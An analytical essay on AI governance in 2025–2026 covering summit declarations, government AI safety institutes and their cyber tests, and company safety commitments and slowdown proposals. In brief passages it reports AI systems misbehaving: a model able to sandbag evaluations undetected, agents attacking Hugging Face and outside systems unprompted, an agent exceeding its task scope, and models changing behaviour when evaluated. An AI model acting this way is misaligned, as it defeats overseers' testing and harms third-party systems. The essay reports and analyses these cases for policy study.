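Optimists argue that refusing to sign the Paris declaration was not a refusal of restraint, because the text had almost nothing on catastrophic risk. They are right, and people who badly wanted restraint agreed. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, urged countries not to sign because the declaration was vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. Wildeford was glad that the United States and Britain stayed out. Mowshowitz thought the text was worse than nothing and that Britain was right to reject it, even though he believed the summit had ended the best hope for international coordination.

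But the argument is weaker for the United States than for Britain. If The Times was right, American officials had asked for the text to leave out existential risk. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, also reports that they objected to it. A government that asks for a warning to be removed deserves no credit for then rejecting the text without it. Mowshowitz made much the same complaint.

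Britain's explanation for not signing is also weaker evidence than optimists would like. The refusal would support their view if Britain wanted stronger commitments on dangerous AI, which is plausible because Britain founded the summits. But Downing Street also said that the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security" (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025)), and a government that stresses opportunity may not want limits. The promised law would be better evidence of what Britain wanted, but Twycross was still describing it as an ambition in July 2025.

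Another optimistic argument, which has some merit, is that governments would not refuse to sign if they thought signatures were meaningless. Refusing embarrassed an ally and drew most of the press coverage, so the two governments must have expected signing to harm them too. If signing can harm a government, signatures can help to show which governments are sincere. But the harm need not have anything to do with AI. An administration that had campaigned against diversity programmes would have looked foolish signing a statement on "inclusive" AI. Its refusal shows that it cared what its supporters would think, but not whether it would feel bound by a promise to delay a model.

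The United States then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, under the same president. This is evidence against the idea that the Trump administration would reject any joint text on AI, however weak. It is much weaker evidence that the administration would accept a strong text, because the New Delhi declaration was not a strong one. Brookings reports that at the same summit Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated his country's total rejection of "global governance of AI". The administration seems to have been willing to sign once the text contained nothing it disliked.

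### If the United States had signed

If Vance had signed the same statement and given the same speech, the statement's critics would probably have said that every major power had agreed to ignore the danger. Transformer criticized the draft before the summit, when the refusals were still only a possibility. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, was already calling it a wasted opportunity and "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". An American signature would not have added any such action.

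Anyone who would have said that should give the refusal itself almost no weight. A signature and a refusal cannot both be signs that coordination is failing, because one of the two was bound to happen. Such a critic can still consistently be pessimistic about Paris because of the text and the speech, which is roughly Mowshowitz's position.

Dennis and her co-authors, by contrast, can fairly count the refusal as a failure. Before the summit they had named a renewed American commitment as a goal, so they would have counted a signature as a success.

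Some optimists fail the same test. They take the American refusal to sign as evidence that governments take signatures seriously, but they would surely have taken an American signature as evidence that even the Trump administration was still committed to the process. If they would have found either outcome encouraging, neither is evidence for their optimism.

A pessimist might reply that a refusal to sign may be stronger evidence than a signature, because refusals are unusual and almost any government will sign an empty text, whatever it thinks about AI. That is a fair point, but the pessimist then has to accept that signing in Paris would have been at least slight evidence in the other direction, and that the American endorsement in New Delhi was too.

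Twenty-two of the governments that signed the Paris statement had also signed a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley. In Paris they accepted a text that omitted the warning and praised the earlier summits in passing. That is evidence for claim A, that governments will not take the danger seriously in time, and it does not depend on what Trump wanted. It is much weaker evidence about claim B, because nobody in Paris proposed a binding limit that governments could have refused.

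The Paris summit also turned out to be a poor guide to the following year. Wildeford had predicted that the mood would shift again in 2026, because opinion on AI had changed every year since 2022. Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised moving security risks out of the summits and into separate channels between the leading countries. In September 2026 the US administration, which had refused to sign in Paris, agreed with China on something close to this.

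## Judge the safety institutes

Companies have fixed flaws that safety institutes found in their models, but no documented case shows an institute's finding stopping or delaying a release. The American government did take two of Anthropic's models off the market for part of June 2026, but it used export controls, and its testing institute was not central to the decision.

### Where an institute could restrain a developer

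Most institutes work in roughly the same way:

1. A developer agrees to give the institute access to a model, often before release.
2. The institute's staff test what the model can do, sometimes on a version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide its abilities.
3. They report the results to the developer and to their own government.
4. They sometimes publish part of what they found.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model, and with which safeguards.

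The institute has no vote on whether a model is released, so it cannot delay the release itself. A private warning may still reveal a flaw that the company wants to fix, and a published one may alarm the company's customers. But the company also controls access to its models, and an institute that embarrasses it may get less access to the next one. That gives the institute a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

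The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by companies themselves or by outside testers they select. This is slightly overstated, because the British institute is a public body that designs its own tests, although it needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model.

An institute can test a model with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, without the company's permission, but only after release. Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model. So an institute can rarely test a model both early enough to warn in time and without the company's consent.

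Neither the British nor the American institute has the legal power to delay or block a release. The European Union comes closest to an exception, because its AI Act lets the European Commission, which runs an AI Office, restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

### The British institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on crime and national security. The institute's page for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and Ritchie and colleagues proposed creating one to oversee the most advanced AI development in Britain.

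The institute is good at running the same tests on rival companies' models. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that it has tested leading models on 95 hacking challenges since 2023. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the hardest challenges on average and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute took this as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models. If the institute kept testing weaker developers this way, its results would also show how quickly outsiders catch up, which claim C depends on.

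### The American centre

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would also guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which gave a body founded to study the dangers of AI the added job of resisting some limits on it.

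By autumn 2026 the American institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one eighth of the British institute's, even though most of the leading developers are American.

Congress may increase the American figure. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient. He proposed $100 million a year and an end to the bill's cap on expert hires, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the centre needed.

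The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration appointed Collin Burns in April 2026, but he left within a week, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the government was in a dispute (Sizov, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the standards agency is now also the centre's acting director.

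The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Trump's science adviser and his national cyber director. Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings the industry dislikes. Others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. But the centre has already stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

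Trump has since set up a Super Intelligence Force, but Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. It therefore doesn't make up for the centre's lack of legal power.

Claim A was that governments would not take the danger seriously in time, and money and staff were part of the test for it. The British institute is solid evidence against that claim, but the American centre is much weaker evidence against it, and the United States matters more because its companies lead the field.

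### The international network

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They included Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, but not China.

For the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already released, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Any international limit would run into the same problem. If two countries agree to ban models above a certain score but run the test slightly differently, each can honestly report that its own model is under the limit. A joint exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

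In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute and the American centre had already dropped "safety" from their names. The network's new name suggests that at least one member found the word awkward, but it doesn't prove that the members' work has changed, and "measurement" is a fair description of what they do together.

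Measurement is also where governments are weakest. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers at institutions in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most were fairly well prepared in their institutions and organisation but less so in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy AI. Many governments seem to have created offices without yet giving them a way to check or stop anything.

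### When findings changed something

The best-documented effects of the safety institutes are repairs to companies' products and safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with other weaknesses to take control of a session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote in the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because of one of the methods government testers found for evading them.

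Both accounts come from companies with an interest in looking responsive, but they are specific, and they show that private reports can make products safer. They are poor evidence of restraint, though, because a company that repairs a flaw in a day can keep selling the product and may feel able to sell it more widely.

The larger delays and restrictions of 2026 came from other decisions.

| Model | What happened | Who decided | Known part of a safety institute |
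|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Only selected partners got access | Anthropic | The British institute tested the model |
| Claude Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew both for part of the month | US Commerce Department | The American centre was not central |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | OpenAI paused it, then released it with more safeguards | OpenAI | Unclear |
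| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | OpenAI released it with tighter safeguards | OpenAI | The British institute tested it before release |

The June case is the most important for judging what governments can do. The Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw the two models, according to Sizov, and lifted it by the end of the month, once Lutnick was satisfied with the company's safety plans. This was restraint imposed by the government, and the closest thing to a binding limit in the American record, but it applied to one company's products for a few weeks and set no general cap on capability. It was not international coordination, because one government acted alone.

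The American centre belongs to the same department, so its lack of power doesn't mean the government has none. A testing body could matter a great deal if officials with such powers relied on it, but there is little sign that they did in June. The White House did not list the centre among the agencies taking part in a programme it launched in July to coordinate the repair of security flaws.

According to the public explanations, OpenAI based its decisions about Astra on its own assessments, though an outside tester may have contributed to any of them. The company paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before release because the model triggered its safety protocols (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, 2026). On 1 September, company officials told reporters that OpenAI had determined the model needed extra safety measures before launch (AsiaOne, *OpenAI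 says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, 2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI said it would not release its next Astra model because the new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, 2026).

Any effect the institutes have had on legislation is harder to trace. Britain's promised law on frontier AI would be the obvious place to look, but it was still only an ambition in mid-2025.

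### The Astra tests of December 2026

On 1 December Britain's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. Unlike its earlier networks, this one had no deliberately planted weakness. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in during every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April the institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

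The institute disclosed the result's limits. It tested the models without the safeguards that apply to public users, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than intended. But the institute calls the result a floor, because the models can probably do more than this network required.

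The dates are important for judging whether the test restrained anyone.

- 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and gives it the company's top rating for cyber capability, "Critical".
- 10 to 13 November: the institute tests a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.
- 17 November: OpenAI publishes its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rates Critical, and launches the model at about the same time.
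- 1 December: the institute publishes its results for both models.

The institute's findings became public nearly three months after one model's release and about two weeks after the other's, so their publication could not have influenced either launch. If the institute affected GPT-6.2 Astra, it did so privately, and there were only four days between the end of its tests and OpenAI's documentation.

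According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that after the institute's test it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The test may have caused these changes, but OpenAI had been moving in this direction since September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra already describes much stronger protections against harmful hacking and more cautious responses to users flagged as high-risk. The company could easily have planned the November safeguards before the institute's test. Comparing a dated plan from early November with the safeguards OpenAI launched would help settle whether the test changed them.

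The most visible response after publication came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design of the simulated network. It published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The advice is sensible, and better defences may prevent a good deal of harm, but it leaves the possible victims to adapt. OpenAI still had both models on the market in early December, and no government had ordered it to change them.

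The episode also slightly supports claim D, that warning incidents will not lead to limits, although a test result is a much weaker shock than an attack on a real company. Only a few days had passed, so a stronger response could still come.

### Measuring for a limit that does not exist yet

Supporters of the institutes can accept most of this and still argue that the work is worth doing. A law against dangerous models needs a reliable test to identify them, and officials can't invent one in the week after a disaster. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma also needs inspectors who can detect cheating. Özcan and colleagues think cooperation between institutes and developers might provide a basis for industry standards, though they stress that such efforts still depend on what each company chooses to do.

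Zero Energy shows both the progress in this work and its gaps. If a law had banned the release of any model that could break into a well-defended network, the institute's result would have been the obvious evidence against both Astra models. OpenAI's lawyers could have pointed to the setup error, the missing security team and the switched-off safeguards, and a court might have agreed. Such flaws are tolerable in research if the researchers disclose them, but a rule that costs a company billions of dollars needs a test that can withstand a determined challenge.

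The tests also go out of date quickly. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the models beat it on first use. A treaty that used it as a threshold would already need a new test. The institute also can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than the network from April.

A binding limit might also give developers a strong reason to hide a model's abilities from an institute, because a high score would mean losing the product. At present they have little reason to do so, since the institute cannot block the model. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to do so, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without detection, though it found no general tendency to misbehave and judged the model better aligned than its predecessor. Today's results come from cooperative companies,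 so they are weak evidence of how well an institute would do against an uncooperative one.

Critics worry instead that testing without authority makes a race look supervised. A company can announce that a government institute examined its model, and customers may take this as approval even if the institute was alarmed. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may reflect a sincere wish for better testing, but it also suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect such testing to burden it much.

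The December results don't fit this criticism well, because they were hardly a certificate of safety. The institute supported OpenAI's highest danger rating, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said publicly that the models "blew through" the tests. The criticism fits the American centre better. If it keeps testing models without publishing the results, companies can still mention the tests, but the public can't find out whether they went badly. Whether an institute informs people or merely reassures them therefore seems to depend more on publication than on budget.

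Closing the institutes also probably wouldn't slow anybody down. Companies were racing before governments tested their models. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the safety promises that companies made at the White House in September. Without public testers, outsiders would depend even more on what the companies chose to tell them. The critics' argument is stronger where politicians use an institute as a reason to put off a law, but the fault there lies with the politicians, who could give the institute legal powers instead.

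### Steps 2 and 3

On the five-step scale, the British institute belongs at step 3, shared testing, because developers let it examine models before release. The network's joint exercises also belong at step 3, though testing a model that anyone could download required no concession from its developer. The American centre is at step 3 when it tests, but since it stopped publishing, it has given outsiders little that would count even as step 2, shared information.

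Step 3 counts as a change in behaviour only if a developer accepts testing that it would otherwise have refused. That is plausible for some early agreements, since companies had not previously let government hackers test their unreleased models. It is less plausible for a company that now lobbies for more funding for its government tester.

To reach step 4, a developer would have to promise in advance to wait if a test went badly. If OpenAI had said before 10 November that it would hold back any model that broke into Zero Energy, and its rivals had promised the same, the institute's twelve runs would have shown within days whether OpenAI would keep its promise.

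## Check whether companies kept their promises

Twenty AI companies have promised, in general terms, to hold back any model they cannot make safe. OpenAI did something close to this in 2026, when it paused one model and withheld another because of its own safety assessments. But Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause development when its safeguards fall short, and the leading companies kept releasing models after their leaders called for a slowdown in September. No public evidence shows that any of them has slowed development since.

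These promises matter because little else applies to the most capable AI systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes voluntary company commitments as the mechanism that governs these systems in practice.

### The promise to stop

The companies made their promise in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024. AGORA's database copy lists the first sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. China's government signed nothing at the summit. More companies had signed by February 2025, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count twenty signatories in all, three of them Chinese.

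Each company agreed to assess its models, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and to explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The Seoul clause is the only promise of restraint among the main soft measures. A government can encourage safety, an institute can test a model and an auditor can inspect a company while the developer keeps to its original schedule, but the clause might require a developer to go without a product. The word "develop" matters as much as "deploy", because a company that finished a dangerous model and used it only inside its own data centres would still break the promise. The clause therefore belongs at step 4 of the scale, promised conditional restraint.

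The promise is still weak because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose two companies build equally capable models. One has promised to stop if a model gives an untrained person any real help in making a dangerous virus, and the other only if a model can guide that person through the whole process. The first company might have to stop while the second releases its model, and both would have kept their word. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the signatories agreed to work with governments and others on defining the thresholds before the Paris summit. Shared thresholds would have removed much of this problem, but governments never produced any.

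### Who published a policy

Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published the safety framework they promised. They put the number of companies with published policies at twelve in December 2025, ten months after the Paris summit. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish and follow such a framework, so a higher count today could reflect companies obeying the law rather than keeping their promises.

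The twelve include most of the leading developers, so the missing eight matter less for when the first AGI is built than for claim C, that outsiders would build it anyway. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed other commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them and fix weaknesses. But a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or help with hacking, without publishing the results.

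A published framework may also describe what a company was already doing. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have caused it. Some of the other companies may not have published one without the summit.

These frameworks mostly require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached one of its thresholds, so it strengthened its protections against theft of the model and against users trying to bypass its safeguards before launching the model. Anthropic kept its promise, probably at some expense. But a framework like this delays a model only when the safeguards are not ready in time.

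OpenAI's decisions to pause GPT-6 Astra and then to withhold the next Astra model are the best evidence that such delays can happen. In each case a condition arose and the company waited, as step 4 requires of each party. But OpenAI acted alone, and there is no sign that it waited because it expected its rivals to do the same. The delay was also short, since OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the second decision.

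### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its framework the commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems, meaning that one company's pause achieves little if the others keep developing.

A sincere company in a stag hunt would do the same if it expected its rivals to race, so the change doesn't prove that Anthropic never meant its promise. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026 its models were far more capable, so it was much more likely to have to act on the promise. Rivals get little assurance from a promise that lasts only until keeping it might put the company at a disadvantage.

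The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul clause, which makes no exception for what rivals do. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had helped Anthropic develop its first framework. Its policy director called the change more evidence that society was not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also feared that, without yes-or-no thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment at which anyone would stop.

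Anthropic's chief executive has since described a different condition for stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can check, at least in principle, whether a model passed a test, but they could not tell when the company's leaders had changed their minds about AI as a whole.

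Pessimists have a good case here. Anthropic, the company best known for its safety policy, withdrew its firmest promise of restraint for the same reason pessimists had always expected such promises to fail. The withdrawal is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would pause as part of an agreement, because an agreement would remove the problem the company cited.

### How companies did on the 2023 White House promises

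A more systematic check on company promises covers an earlier and milder set. The White House collected eight commitments from fifteen companies in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. A company could keep all eight and still build AGI as fast as possible. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find flaws, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also promised to label AI-made content, report what their models can do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

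Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their exact wording. They scored each of the 16 companies using only evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a point only if they found enough. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (about 76%). The whole team settled the rest.

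The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Area | Average score | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made content | 92% | Half the companies made no audio or image models, and could satisfy the questions without doing anything |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them |
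| Testing models by attacking them | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | The paper counts Palantir in two different ways |

The paper's summary gives a score of 17% for protecting model weights, but its results give 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which the paper lists among the companies that scored zero but gives full marks in its results table. Protecting weights was the worst area by either figure. This weakens the hope that a few responsible developers could restrain AGI, because a rival or criminal who steals the weights gets the finished model without having promised anything.

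Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company might protect its model weights very well but get no credit because it said nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons. A score of 53% therefore does not mean that companies broke half their promises. Vague wording also made scoring harder. Nobody had defined what counts as protecting children, for instance, so Meta got that point for working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

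The study also can't show what companies would have done without the promises. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better, which is the screening problem von Stein described for treaties. They recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done, so the public can see whether a promise changed anything.

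### The call for a slowdown

Amodei (2026) went well beyond the 2023 promises in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

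The essay is evidence against the strongest version of claim D, that warning incidents will not change anything. A visible incident that injured nobody helped persuade the head of a leading company to ask for a slowdown. But claim D is about limits and delays, and asking for a slowdown does not count as either.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

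1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

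Anthropic committed only to the first step, which involves outside inspection but no delay. The second step would slow development, but it depends on other companies and, for some measures, on government support. Amodei also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Reports that Anthropic had promised to slow down were therefore wrong, though outside inspection would make a later promise to slow down easier to trust.

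Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that OpenAI's Altman and xAI's Musk both responded favourably to a proposal for joint limits. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, also describes company leaders supporting the call. Leaders give up little by supporting such a proposal while no limits exist, so these statements are mainly evidence that they were willing to talk.

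Karpf objects to letting the industry decide its own pace. He points out that when Amodei wrote, Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A company in the lead can benefit from a slowdown that keeps everyone in place. That is a good reason to have somebody else set the rules, but the slowdown would still count as restraint, because selfish motives wouldn't make it delay AGI any less.

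David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, replied that the companies were free to slow down. That is true of each company individually, since no law requires it to race, but it is a poor answer to a request for joint limits. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may break competition law, which is one reason they might want the government's help. A company that would slow down if its rivals did also needs some assurance that they will, and permission to stop doesn't provide it. Still, Sacks had a point about sincerity. A company with a comfortable lead could have slowed down a little on its own, which would have been more convincing than publishing an essay.

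### What the companies signed at the White House

Six company leaders signed the White House accord on 29 September: Amodei, Musk, Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control.

- Developers monitor their models' capabilities and aims during training and use, and make sure that models do not break into other systems.
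- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They could start without waiting for Congress or for one another, so the accord has fewer conditions than most of the autumn's proposals.

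The layers address a real problem. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that received such warnings directly might have acted on them. But while the accord requires companies to fix problems, none of the four layers requires them to delay a model until they have. The accord restrains companies less than the commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had signed at Seoul more than two years earlier.

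The audits may also be weaker than they sound. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then review them favourably. Two companies could both keep the promise even if one had a thorough inspection and the other had a narrow one that left out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she would profit from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. A deeper problem, according to Rost, is that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Even an honest auditor with full access might then misjudge a model.

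Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord had no announced means of enforcement. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, even though the accord relies on outside auditors. The signatories disagreed with the administration about what they had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord a start, whereas Basu reports that Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

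### Proposals for a limit on capability

By November, Amodei was asking for laws. His second essay outlines a framework with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, so it had started to keep the one commitment it made in September. Amodei wrote that the company had also taken first steps towards the rest of the framework, which it hoped to formalize over time.

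Amodei explains why a company might do this alone. If Anthropic adopts a good practice and recruits choose it for that reason, other companies will copy the practice to compete for staff. This seems plausible for embedded evaluators, which cost a company little compared with its revenue. It is less plausible for slowing down, because a company that falls behind may also become less attractive to recruits. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

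Altman and Brockman made OpenAI's proposal on 30 November. They suggested that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Of the autumn's company proposals, this comes closest to a shared version of the Seoul clause, but OpenAI did not promise to stop at any particular limit if other companies refused to agree.

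OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

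Kaplan also warned that a cap on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. A model can become much better at hacking or research this way without becoming much better at predicting text, so the cap might change how companies build dangerous models without delaying those models. His objection is serious, although a company that wanted no limit at all could raise it too. His offer to collaborate and his decision to publish figures count slightly in Anthropic's favour.

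| Statement | What the party undertook by itself | What it left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 12 September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Limits on the pace of progress, then agreements between states |
| Altman and Musk, September | Support for the call | Any actual slowdown |
| White House accord, 29 September | Controls, audits, a board committee and regular meetings | Turning these steps into law |
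| Amodei, November | First voluntary steps towards his framework | Laws, including a speed limit |
| OpenAI, 30 November | No delay of its own | Agreement among companies on limits |
| Anthropic, 4 December | Published figures and an offer to collaborate | Agreement on a better measure |

No party in the table promised to delay a particular model or training run. These statements therefore belong below step 4, though several describe what a step 4 agreement might contain.

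### Did anyone slow down?

The companies' releases show no sign of a slowdown. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing, but Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. That money would pay for further development.

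METR published two measurements in November. For the first, published on 5 November, it used internal data from Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. The assessment covers October 2026, the month after Amodei's call.

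METR's second report, on 20 November, found that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

These figures are strong evidence that AI progress had not stopped or returned to its earlier pace by the autumn, but weaker evidence that nobody had held back. Anthropic could have held back in some way in October and still improved its models twice as fast as before, because AI was making its researchers so much more productive. Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast.

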